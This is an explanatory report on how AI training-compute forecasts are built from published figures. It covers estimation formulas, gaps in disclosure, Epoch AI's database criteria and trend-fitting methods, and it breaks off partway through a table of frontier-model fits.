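# How reliable are compute forecasts built from scattered published results?

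## What compute forecasts predict and what they are built from

A compute forecast estimates how much computation developers will use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models in some future year, how much they will need to reach some level of performance, or what that computation will cost. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the model over huge amounts of data and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make its answers slightly better. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it can be counted. The count is worth predicting because models trained with more computation have generally performed better. Developers often don't publish it, so most forecasters piece their data together from research papers, company announcements and outside estimates. Researchers disagree about how far forecasts can rely on such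 data.

### Units and curves

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which chips perform them. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A cluster of chips that runs at 10²⁰ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years.

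Numbers like these only fit on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. The step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ is as long as the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, although the second adds ten times as many operations. On this scale, 3 × 10²⁵ is almost halfway between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. *Trends in AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for the largest language models since 2020. At that rate, a record of 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 5 × 10²⁶ after one year and 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor, which here is 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 0.43 years (5.2 months). A tenfold rise takes 1 ÷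 0.699 years, about 17 months. Small errors in the yearly factor compound, so a forecaster who assumes 5 when the truth is 4 will be too high by a factor of 9 after ten years.

A power law relates two quantities without reference to time. Multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Suppose the compute needed grows as (1/error) to the power *p*, called the compute exponent, and that *p* is 3. Each halving of the error then takes 2³ = 8 times the compute, so three halvings, from 20 to 2.5 per cent, take 512 times the compute. If *p* is really 4, they take 4,096 times, so a fairly small mistake in the exponent makes the estimate eight times too low.

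Researchers call such a formula a scaling law when they fit it to AI models to relate error or loss to compute, model size or data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit the best-known scaling laws for language models to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and to a refinement by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022.

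### Three questions

Developers will decide how much compute the largest model of 2030 uses, within the limits of what they can pay for. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats that amount as the product of the money spent on the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Money varies most. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the biggest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion if progress disappoints and investment levels off, $200 billion if the past trend continues, and about $1 trillion if investors become convinced that widespread automation is close. The scenarios share the same assumptions about chips and run length, but spending in the highest is more than thirty times that in the lowest. Supply also matters, because although the leading laboratories have lately expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown, Epoch AI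 points out that their growth will depend more directly on growth in the total once they hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute.

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance depends on technology and can change without anyone spending more. Its fall over time is called algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts this fall at a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. At that pace, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.9 × 10²⁵ next year and 8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

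Forecasting cost requires an answer to one of the other two questions, plus prices. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 5 times a year, their cost should grow by about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4 times. That is close to Epoch AI's separate figure of 3.5 for the growth of training costs, but the match is only a rough check because the chip figure covers the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall even as the largest runs get more expensive. Better algorithms divide the compute needed by 3.5 each year and better chips divide the price of the remaining compute by 1.49, so the cost falls about fivefold.

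OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But new methods of post-training, the stage after a model's long first pass over bulk data (pre-training), made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a run with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training replaces one with $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

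None of this forced OpenAI to train with less compute, since it could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI infers, from outside the company, that OpenAI didn't because this would have taken experiments, data and above all time, while competitors were pressing. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the technology but wrong about the size of the training run.

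The same case shows that the largest model is not necessarily the best. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while compute for the very largest models was growing by a factor of 5 each year. Developing a model also costs more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship model that year used a smaller training run.

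### Two kinds of evidence

Most forecasts start from heterogeneous published results, meaning figures gathered from papers and disclosures that differ in model, data, method, date and reporting. The usual source is Epoch AI's database of notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) bases its forecast on this database and lists the criteria for inclusion. A model needs to meet only one of them: more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or indisputable historical importance.

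For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models but had compute figures for only 44, and those figures vary in quality. For its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimated the compute for Aramco's Metabrain from the model's parameter count and dataset size. It estimated the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by working backwards from the model's scores on standard tests. Forecasters can include the Claude estimate in a trend over time, with some caution, but they can't use it to measure how compute affects test scores, because it was derived from those scores.

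In a controlled scaling study, one team trains many models by the same recipe and varies only size, data or compute, so it can attribute differences in the results to what it varied. Outsiders can partly approximate this with model families that a developer releases in several sizes. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to compare training compute with "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. On logarithmic scales, a single slope shared by both families explained about 91 per cent of the variation within them, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened slightly at the top. One likely reason is that all the Llama models trained on the same data, so data did not grow in proportion to model size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues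 do not call the result decisive, because it rests on only two families.

Critics, including those who objected to a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues, argue that a curve fitted to scattered results mixes the effect of compute with every other difference between the models. They say nobody should rely on such a curve where controlled experiments exist. Defenders reply that a controlled experiment keeps the recipe fixed and so misses innovations across the field, which over several years can change the answer more than anything in the experiment.

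### Who uses the forecasts, and what a factor of ten does

Some laws now set thresholds for training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which brings extra duties. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A state department must advise by January 2027, and annually after that, on whether the definition containing this threshold needs updating. Developers also have to forecast compute. The trade site PPC Land reports that EU guidelines require them to notify the Commission within two weeks once they expect a model to meet the EU threshold, which can happen while they are still planning the training.

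Regulators would like to know how many models such lines will catch. Kumar and Manning projected the total worldwide by the end of 2028, a broader group than the models that any one law will cover:

| Training compute | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 27 models | 9–56 |

If every model used a tenth of the projected compute, 81 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 165, and 27 would exceed 10²⁶ instead of 81. These are the counts the table gives for thresholds ten times higher. Both fall below the lower end of the forecast interval for their threshold. For a single developer, the error can decide whether the extra duties apply, since 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the EU's threshold and 3 × 10²⁴ is not.

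Investors have far less room for error. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a company has to order computing power against revenue it does not have yet. If Anthropic bought on the expectation of $1 trillion in revenue and took in $800 billion, he said, nothing could keep it from bankruptcy. That shortfall of a fifth is in revenue, not compute, but the size of the compute order depends on expected revenue. With chip prices and run length fixed, a tenfold error in compute would turn the $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's middle scenario into one costing $20 billion or $2 trillion. Epoch AI expects investors to protect themselves by expanding compute in tenfold steps and checking the returns before each new one, in which case a tenfold error amounts to one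 whole round of investment.

The third group of users forecasts when AI will reach some capability, a date that people in the field call an AI timeline. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow in step, the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of tasks AI agents can complete at a given reliability, is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the simple trend continues, AI agents complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029; with the slowdown, they do so in 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. These results assume that compute,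 not research labour, limits improvements in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable, and it excludes a future in which AI speeds up its own development by doing the researchers' work.

Those delays come from a change in the growth rate. A one-off tenfold error in the level of compute matters less while growth is fast, because at 5 times a year developers make up the missing factor in 17 months. At 2.5 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, they take 30 months. Other timeline models are much more sensitive. Sarma and colleagues, in a review mostly drafted by language models and then checked by people, discuss Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast, which is based on the computing capacity of the human brain. They write that estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the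 biological assumptions can shift the forecast by decades. Steady growth at today's pace could not produce shifts that large. A tenfold error would move a date by twenty years only if compute were growing by about 12 per cent a year.

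## Collecting training-compute figures and handling the gaps

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers of the largest models often publish neither set of figures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators in 2025 and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first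 time.

### Calculating an unpublished figure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token, with one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Together they make 6 operations, which gives the usual formula:

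training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the data more than once, each pass counts. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this rarely matters much. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent.

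Hardware accounting starts from the machines instead:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. A wrong guess within that range adds little error to a compute estimate. Not knowing the number format can add more, because chips work much faster with short, less precise numbers. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it for a week on a single chip, but not the precision or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

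Meta published enough about Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, to estimate its training compute from either its parameter and token counts or its chip-hours. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass. Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

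- By operations: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- By hardware: 1,720,320 × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The two compute estimates for Llama 2 70B are 9 per cent apart. Meta's headline figure of 3.3 million chip-hours covers the whole Llama 2 family, so using it for the 70B model alone would nearly double the hardware estimate. Epoch AI's entry for the model is 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which falls between the two estimates. The entry also gives a utilisation of 41.9 per cent, which is exactly 8.1 × 10²³ divided by the most the chips could have done in the time. This figure seems to have been calculated from the compute estimate, so it can't be used to check it.

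Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is good agreement, given that forecasters worry about factors of ten. But all 23 models came from developers that had disclosed enough for both calculations, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate estimates are for companies that disclose almost nothing.

### Inference from test scores and company resources

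When a developer doesn't disclose a model's size, training data or hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. It repeats this over many benchmarks, checks that the estimate stays similar when it leaves some results out, and takes into account what it knows about the company's computing resources.

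This works only if the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models behind the curve. If a new model gets the same scores from a tenth of the compute, the curve will overstate the model's compute tenfold. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting to models of similar efficiency. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Even so, a curve goes out of date. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a year-old curve will overstate a new model's compute by about that much.

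As with the Claude 3 Opus estimate, a figure obtained this way is not evidence that compute improves capability, because the point will lie on or near the existing curve however much compute the developer used. A few dozen such points would make the relationship look tighter than it is and hide any improvement in algorithms. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can identify them.

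Estimates based on a company's resources avoid this circularity, but they mostly give an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates to put OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development and the rest to serving users. If OpenAI had used the research half for a single 100-day training run, at 40 per cent of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the run would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, so the largest real run was probably far smaller. Dividing a financial budget by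 the price of a chip-hour also gives mostly an upper limit, for the same reason.

Epoch AI gives its entries one of three confidence labels, each meant as a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 31. GPT-4 is Speculative because its estimate depends on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. For a Speculative entry of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the interval runs from about 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, nearly three orders of magnitude. Most published charts show such an entry as a dot like any other, though Epoch AI's own charts mark it with a small question mark.

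### What to count

Two people with full access to a developer's records could still report different totals, because they might include different work. Epoch AI counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on. Companies that sell models in the EU should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when deciding whether it exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which counts computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

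| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning | Counts, under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
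| Training separate models that the developer then merges into one | Counts for all of them | Counts for all of them, with any shared base model counted once |
| Training existing models that become parts of a mixture-of-experts model | Counts for all of them | Counts for the largest only |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the ones that score well. Making the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. According to Erben and colleagues, the 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. For language models, the share of compute used in post-training varies too much for a standard correction. Post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1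 reasoning model, while one preference-tuning stage of the open model Tülu 405B took about one part in 80,000 of the total.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. If ten tokens are generated for every one kept, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so counting generation makes the total for this part of the data more than four times as large. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data because it resembles any other dataset and because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a text. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals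 list synthetic data generation among the things to count.

The rule for counting reused models can matter even more. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their training compute, as the Commission's rule implies, gives 10²⁶ FLOP, while counting only the largest figure gives 10²⁵. They prefer the largest figure as a practical default for this kind of combination because the result is unlikely to be ten times as capable, though they admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, raises a similar problem. Neither rule counts the compute used to train the large model, so the small one can look very efficient when much of its ability came from compute recorded elsewhere.

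A forecast of how many chips a company will buy should count failed training runs, because the company has to pay for those too. A regulator who wants to know what went into a particular model can reasonably leave them out.

The Commission lets developers use either operation counting or hardware accounting, and every operation counts equally whatever the number format. The developer must document its assumptions, and the estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, without exceeding the permitted error. Outsiders should expect much larger errors, since even Epoch AI's highest-confidence label allows a factor of three.

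### Which models enter the data

By November 2026 Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, with training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38 per cent. It grew out of a dataset that had just over 120 models in 2022. Most trend studies use a subset that Epoch AI calls notable, which had 1,128 models. A model needs to meet only one of the criteria for notability, and the ones that Kumar and Manning listed still mostly hold. But Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000, not 1,000. The threshold for training cost is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that they judge similarly important.

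Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the public page for the database, still listed the citation threshold as 1,000 in July 2026. The same page defines frontier models as the top 10 by training compute at release, while the documentation uses the top 5, and that choice affects the growth rate a forecaster finds. Anyone who fits a trend to this data should keep a dated copy and state which definition they used.

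The inclusion criteria can also bias the results. An expensive model qualifies on cost alone, however badly it performs, while a cheap one has to do something exceptional, such as set a record or attract thousands of citations. The small models in the data are therefore unusually good for their size, and the large ones less so. A line fitted to performance against compute in this sample will probably be too flat and understate how much extra compute improves performance. Ordinary small models are missing almost by design. *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which Epoch AI gives as an example of a paper that fails the criteria, trained small models to study how performance changes with compute and did not try to set a record.

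Smaller models are more likely to be missing from the data if they are recent, which makes average compute in the latest year look higher than it was. The cost threshold rises with the most expensive model, so once a developer has spent $1 billion on a training run, a new model must cost $10 million to qualify by cost. New papers have not had time to collect 5,000 citations. Epoch AI also adds prominent releases within days but sometimes takes months to add less prominent ones. Trends in the very largest models are much less affected, because those models qualify easily and rarely go unnoticed, provided that somebody can estimate their compute.

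### Costa's audit

In August 2026 that condition failed for a large part of the frontier. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that he couldn't without strong additional assumptions, so he published an audit of the data instead. The audit covers 27 closed and 35 open-weight systems up to 12 August 2026. Open-weight means that anyone can download the system's parameters. Costa took compute figures mainly from Epoch AI and time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

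| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a training-compute figure | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute figure, but none had a METR time horizon. In total, 43 systems had a compute figure and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both, so a forecaster relating the two has seven points, which cluster in time. A line through them looks smooth, but it can't show whether the improvement came from compute, better algorithms, better data or a change in the testing.

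Costa asks five questions of the evidence behind a forecast:

1. Is it clear what the forecast predicts, and for which population of systems?
2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome?
3. When a benchmark changes version, has someone linked the old scores to the new ones, or only placed them end to end?
4. Does the record include the test conditions, such as the tools and computing budget the model had?
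5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for many results coming from the same source?

Costa compared seven systems that had results on both version 1.0 of METR's time-horizon measure and its replacement, version 1.1. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so a trend that joined the two would mix real progress with the change in measurement. His 95 per cent interval runs from just above 2 to about 2.6, and he calculates that reliably detecting a discrepancy half as large would take around 31 shared systems. METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results, or 73 per cent. Costa doesn't hold this against METR, but results that share the same tasks and methods can share the same errors, and counting them as independent confirmations would make a forecast look too certain.

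The percentages describe Costa's sample, not AI as a whole. He chose the systems partly because they had the records his planned analysis needed, and he lists four that he knows he left out. The complete absence of time horizons for open models is easier to fix than it looks, since Whitfill and colleagues compared compute with time horizon in two open families. Anyone with enough money can run more tests on a model they can download, but nobody outside the companies can fill in the 19 missing compute figures.

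### Working with the gaps

The simplest way to handle missing compute figures is to drop every model without one, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) began with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. This method is safe if the gaps are random, because the remaining models still represent the ones dropped.

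Costa argues that disclosure depends on whether a model is open, who made it and when, so the gaps in compute data are not random. Such gaps can distort estimates of growth. Suppose that one year the open models all use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an equal number of closed models all use 2 × 10²⁵, and everyone publishes. The next year both groups use five times as much, but the closed developers stop publishing. The geometric mean of the published figures rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, so compute appears to have grown by a factor of 1.6, although every developer increased it by a factor of 5.

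When gaps depend only on observable things, such as access and year, statisticians usually fill each one using similar cases with known values. The estimate for a closed model from 2026 would therefore be based on other closed models from 2026, but Costa's sample has none with known compute. The gaps may also depend on the missing numbers themselves, for instance if companies are most secretive about their largest runs or about unexpectedly small ones, and we can't tell from the published data whether they do.

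A forecaster can bound the effect of missing figures by fitting the trend twice, once with the lowest plausible value for each missing model and once with the highest. The company's chip stock can supply the upper value, and the most efficient known model with similar performance can suggest the lower one. The resulting range may be wide. If the largest model of two years ago used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and today's used between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷, compute grew by a factor of between 2.2 and 12 per year. Narrowing that range would require better information about today's model, which curve fitting can't provide.

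Imputation replaces each missing value with an estimate and an explicit error range. The forecaster draws a value at random from each model's range, fits the trend, and repeats this many times, so that the spread of the fitted trends includes the uncertainty in the data. But the errors may be correlated. Suppose the estimates for all 19 missing models are good to within a factor of 31. Independent errors would largely cancel, making the average good to within a factor of about 2.2, but if the errors all came from the same mistaken assumption about efficiency, the average would be no better than a single estimate. Most real cases will be somewhere in between, so a forecaster should try both extremes. Values imputed from benchmark scores must still be left out of any analysis of compute against capability.

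Fitting open and closed models separately also helps, because it shows how little data supports the closed trend. In Costa's sample, the open trend rests on 35 documented systems and the closed trend on eight, none of them from 2026. A forecaster shouldn't fit only the open models and present the line as the frontier. That would assume that the gap between the two groups stays constant, which can't be checked without the missing figures.

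Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful for some questions without compute figures. His sample has 26 systems with a time horizon and a release date, compared with seven with a time horizon and a compute figure. But a trend over time can't be used to predict what will happen if spending on compute slows down.

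## Fitting the growth of training compute over time

To estimate how fast training compute is growing, a forecaster needs only each model's release date and training compute. The forecaster fits a line through these points and takes the growth rate from its slope. The result depends on which models are included and whether the line has to be straight. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data and published the results of many variations, which show how much each choice matters.

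### From points to a growth rate

Compute multiplies from year to year, so the forecaster takes its logarithm before fitting:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × release date

Here b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, and compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. The standard method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is

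b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, y is the logarithm of its compute, and a bar marks an average. Four models that set records when they came out are enough to show the calculation. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| Model | Years after January 2020 | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 |
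| PaLM | 2.25 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.93 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 |
| Grok 3 | 5.13 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 26.54 |

The average date is 2.93 and the average logarithm is 25.03. The fraction's numerator is 8.32 and its denominator is 12.70, so b is 0.655. Compute grew by a factor of 10^0.655, or 4.5, each year and doubled every 5.5 months. Without logarithms, Grok 3 would determine almost all of the fit, because it used over 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

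Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting a trend to record-holding models, because a few unusual projects dominate that group. Epoch AI based its main estimate on all 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 that had a compute figure, compared with 98 models in the 2022 paper. It found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 4.4 in the older data.

Individual models typically fall about 1.8 orders of magnitude from this line, a factor of roughly 60, because the sample mixes small academic models with the largest commercial ones. The line is of little use for estimating any one model's compute, but with hundreds of models the average slope can still be fairly precise.

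Epoch AI used the bootstrap to estimate how precise the growth rate is. It drew 333 models at random from the 333, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appeared several times and more than a third didn't appear. It then fitted a line to that sample and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 90 per cent of the slopes forms the interval, which for notable models runs from 3.7 to 4.6 times a year.

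Growth rates fitted to short periods have much wider intervals. For models released after February 2022 alone, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 8 at the lower limit and about 230,000 at the upper. Small samples also widen the interval. Sevilla and colleagues had data on only 13 game-playing systems, and their interval included the possibility that compute for such systems was shrinking.

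### Errors that cancel and gaps that don't

Compute figures contain errors, but random errors only add scatter, which makes the fitted slope less certain without biasing it. If an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, whatever the model's age, the errors push each end of the line up as often as down.

For notable models even that effect is small. If every figure had the error that Epoch AI allows for its "Likely" label, a factor of 10 either way at 90 per cent confidence, the errors would make up about a ninth of the squared scatter around the line. Removing them would narrow the interval by only about 6 per cent. Frontier models lie much closer to their own line, so the same errors would make up most of their scatter. Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each figure in every bootstrap sample by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for uncertain estimates.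 That range now looks too narrow for frontier models, since GPT-4's figure could be off by a factor of 31.

Random errors in compute do not bias the fitted slope when compute is on the vertical axis. When a forecaster instead uses compute to predict test scores, these errors make the slope too flat, because they spread the points sideways without changing the scores.

Missing large recent models lower the fitted growth rate, because the gaps are all at the recent end of the line. If the training compute of each year's largest model grows fivefold a year over six years, but the largest known figure in each of the last two years is only a tenth of the true one, the fitted growth rate falls from 5 to just under 3 times a year. Bootstrapping can't reveal this error, because it only resamples the models that have figures.

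Gaps in published data can distort growth estimates even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53). The product of these rates is 3.6 times a year, but a direct fit to training compute gave 4.2. The rates disagree because each comes from a slightly different set of models, depending on which details the developers reported. When Epoch AI used only models with all three details, the product grew 4.3 times a year.

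A later refit to 428 notable models estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, with an interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The newest model in that sample dates from September 2025, and the sample has no figures for GPT-5, Gemini 2 or Claude 4. The interval doesn't account for missing models, or for bias in the compute estimates, which Epoch AI states it assumes are unbiased. It is unclear whether including the missing models would raise or lower the growth rate, because undisclosed figures are not always the largest. GPT-5, for example, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

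### Straight lines, bends and jumps

A straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a single growth rate for the whole period. Epoch AI also tried a line that bends at some date, a line that bends and jumps to a new level, and a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. A bent line always fits the existing points at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a bent line with a bend of zero. The forecaster therefore needs a way to tell whether the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

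One way is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the fit, and L is the likelihood of the observed figures under the fitted line. A lower BIC is better. A closer fit lowers the BIC by raising L, but each extra adjustable quantity adds ln(n) to the BIC, which is 5.8 for 333 models. As a rule of thumb for comparing two fits, Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, treats a BIC difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

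Cross-validation directly tests how well a fitted line predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI used the tenfold version, in which a program divides the models into ten groups, fits the line to nine of them and measures its errors on the tenth. The program does this for each group in turn and averages the squared errors. A line that bends to follow accidents in the data will predict the left-out models badly.

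Epoch AI placed the bend at the date with the lowest BIC, excluding dates that left fewer than ten models on either side. Among all notable models, neither BIC nor cross-validation supported a bend. The straight line's BIC was 6 points lower, and the two fits had the same cross-validation error. The best date for the bend was December 2018, but its interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period. The interval for annual growth after the bend ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x, presumably because in some bootstrap samples the bend came so late that only a few months followed it.

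The evidence for a bend or jump is much stronger for frontier models, defined as those in the top 10 by compute when released. The straight line gives growth of 5.3 times a year, but the lines with a bend or jump have far lower BICs. The growth rate after the bend depends heavily on two Go-playing programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other models of the time.

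| Line fitted to the top 10 | BIC without the two programs | Recent growth | BIC with them | Recent growth |
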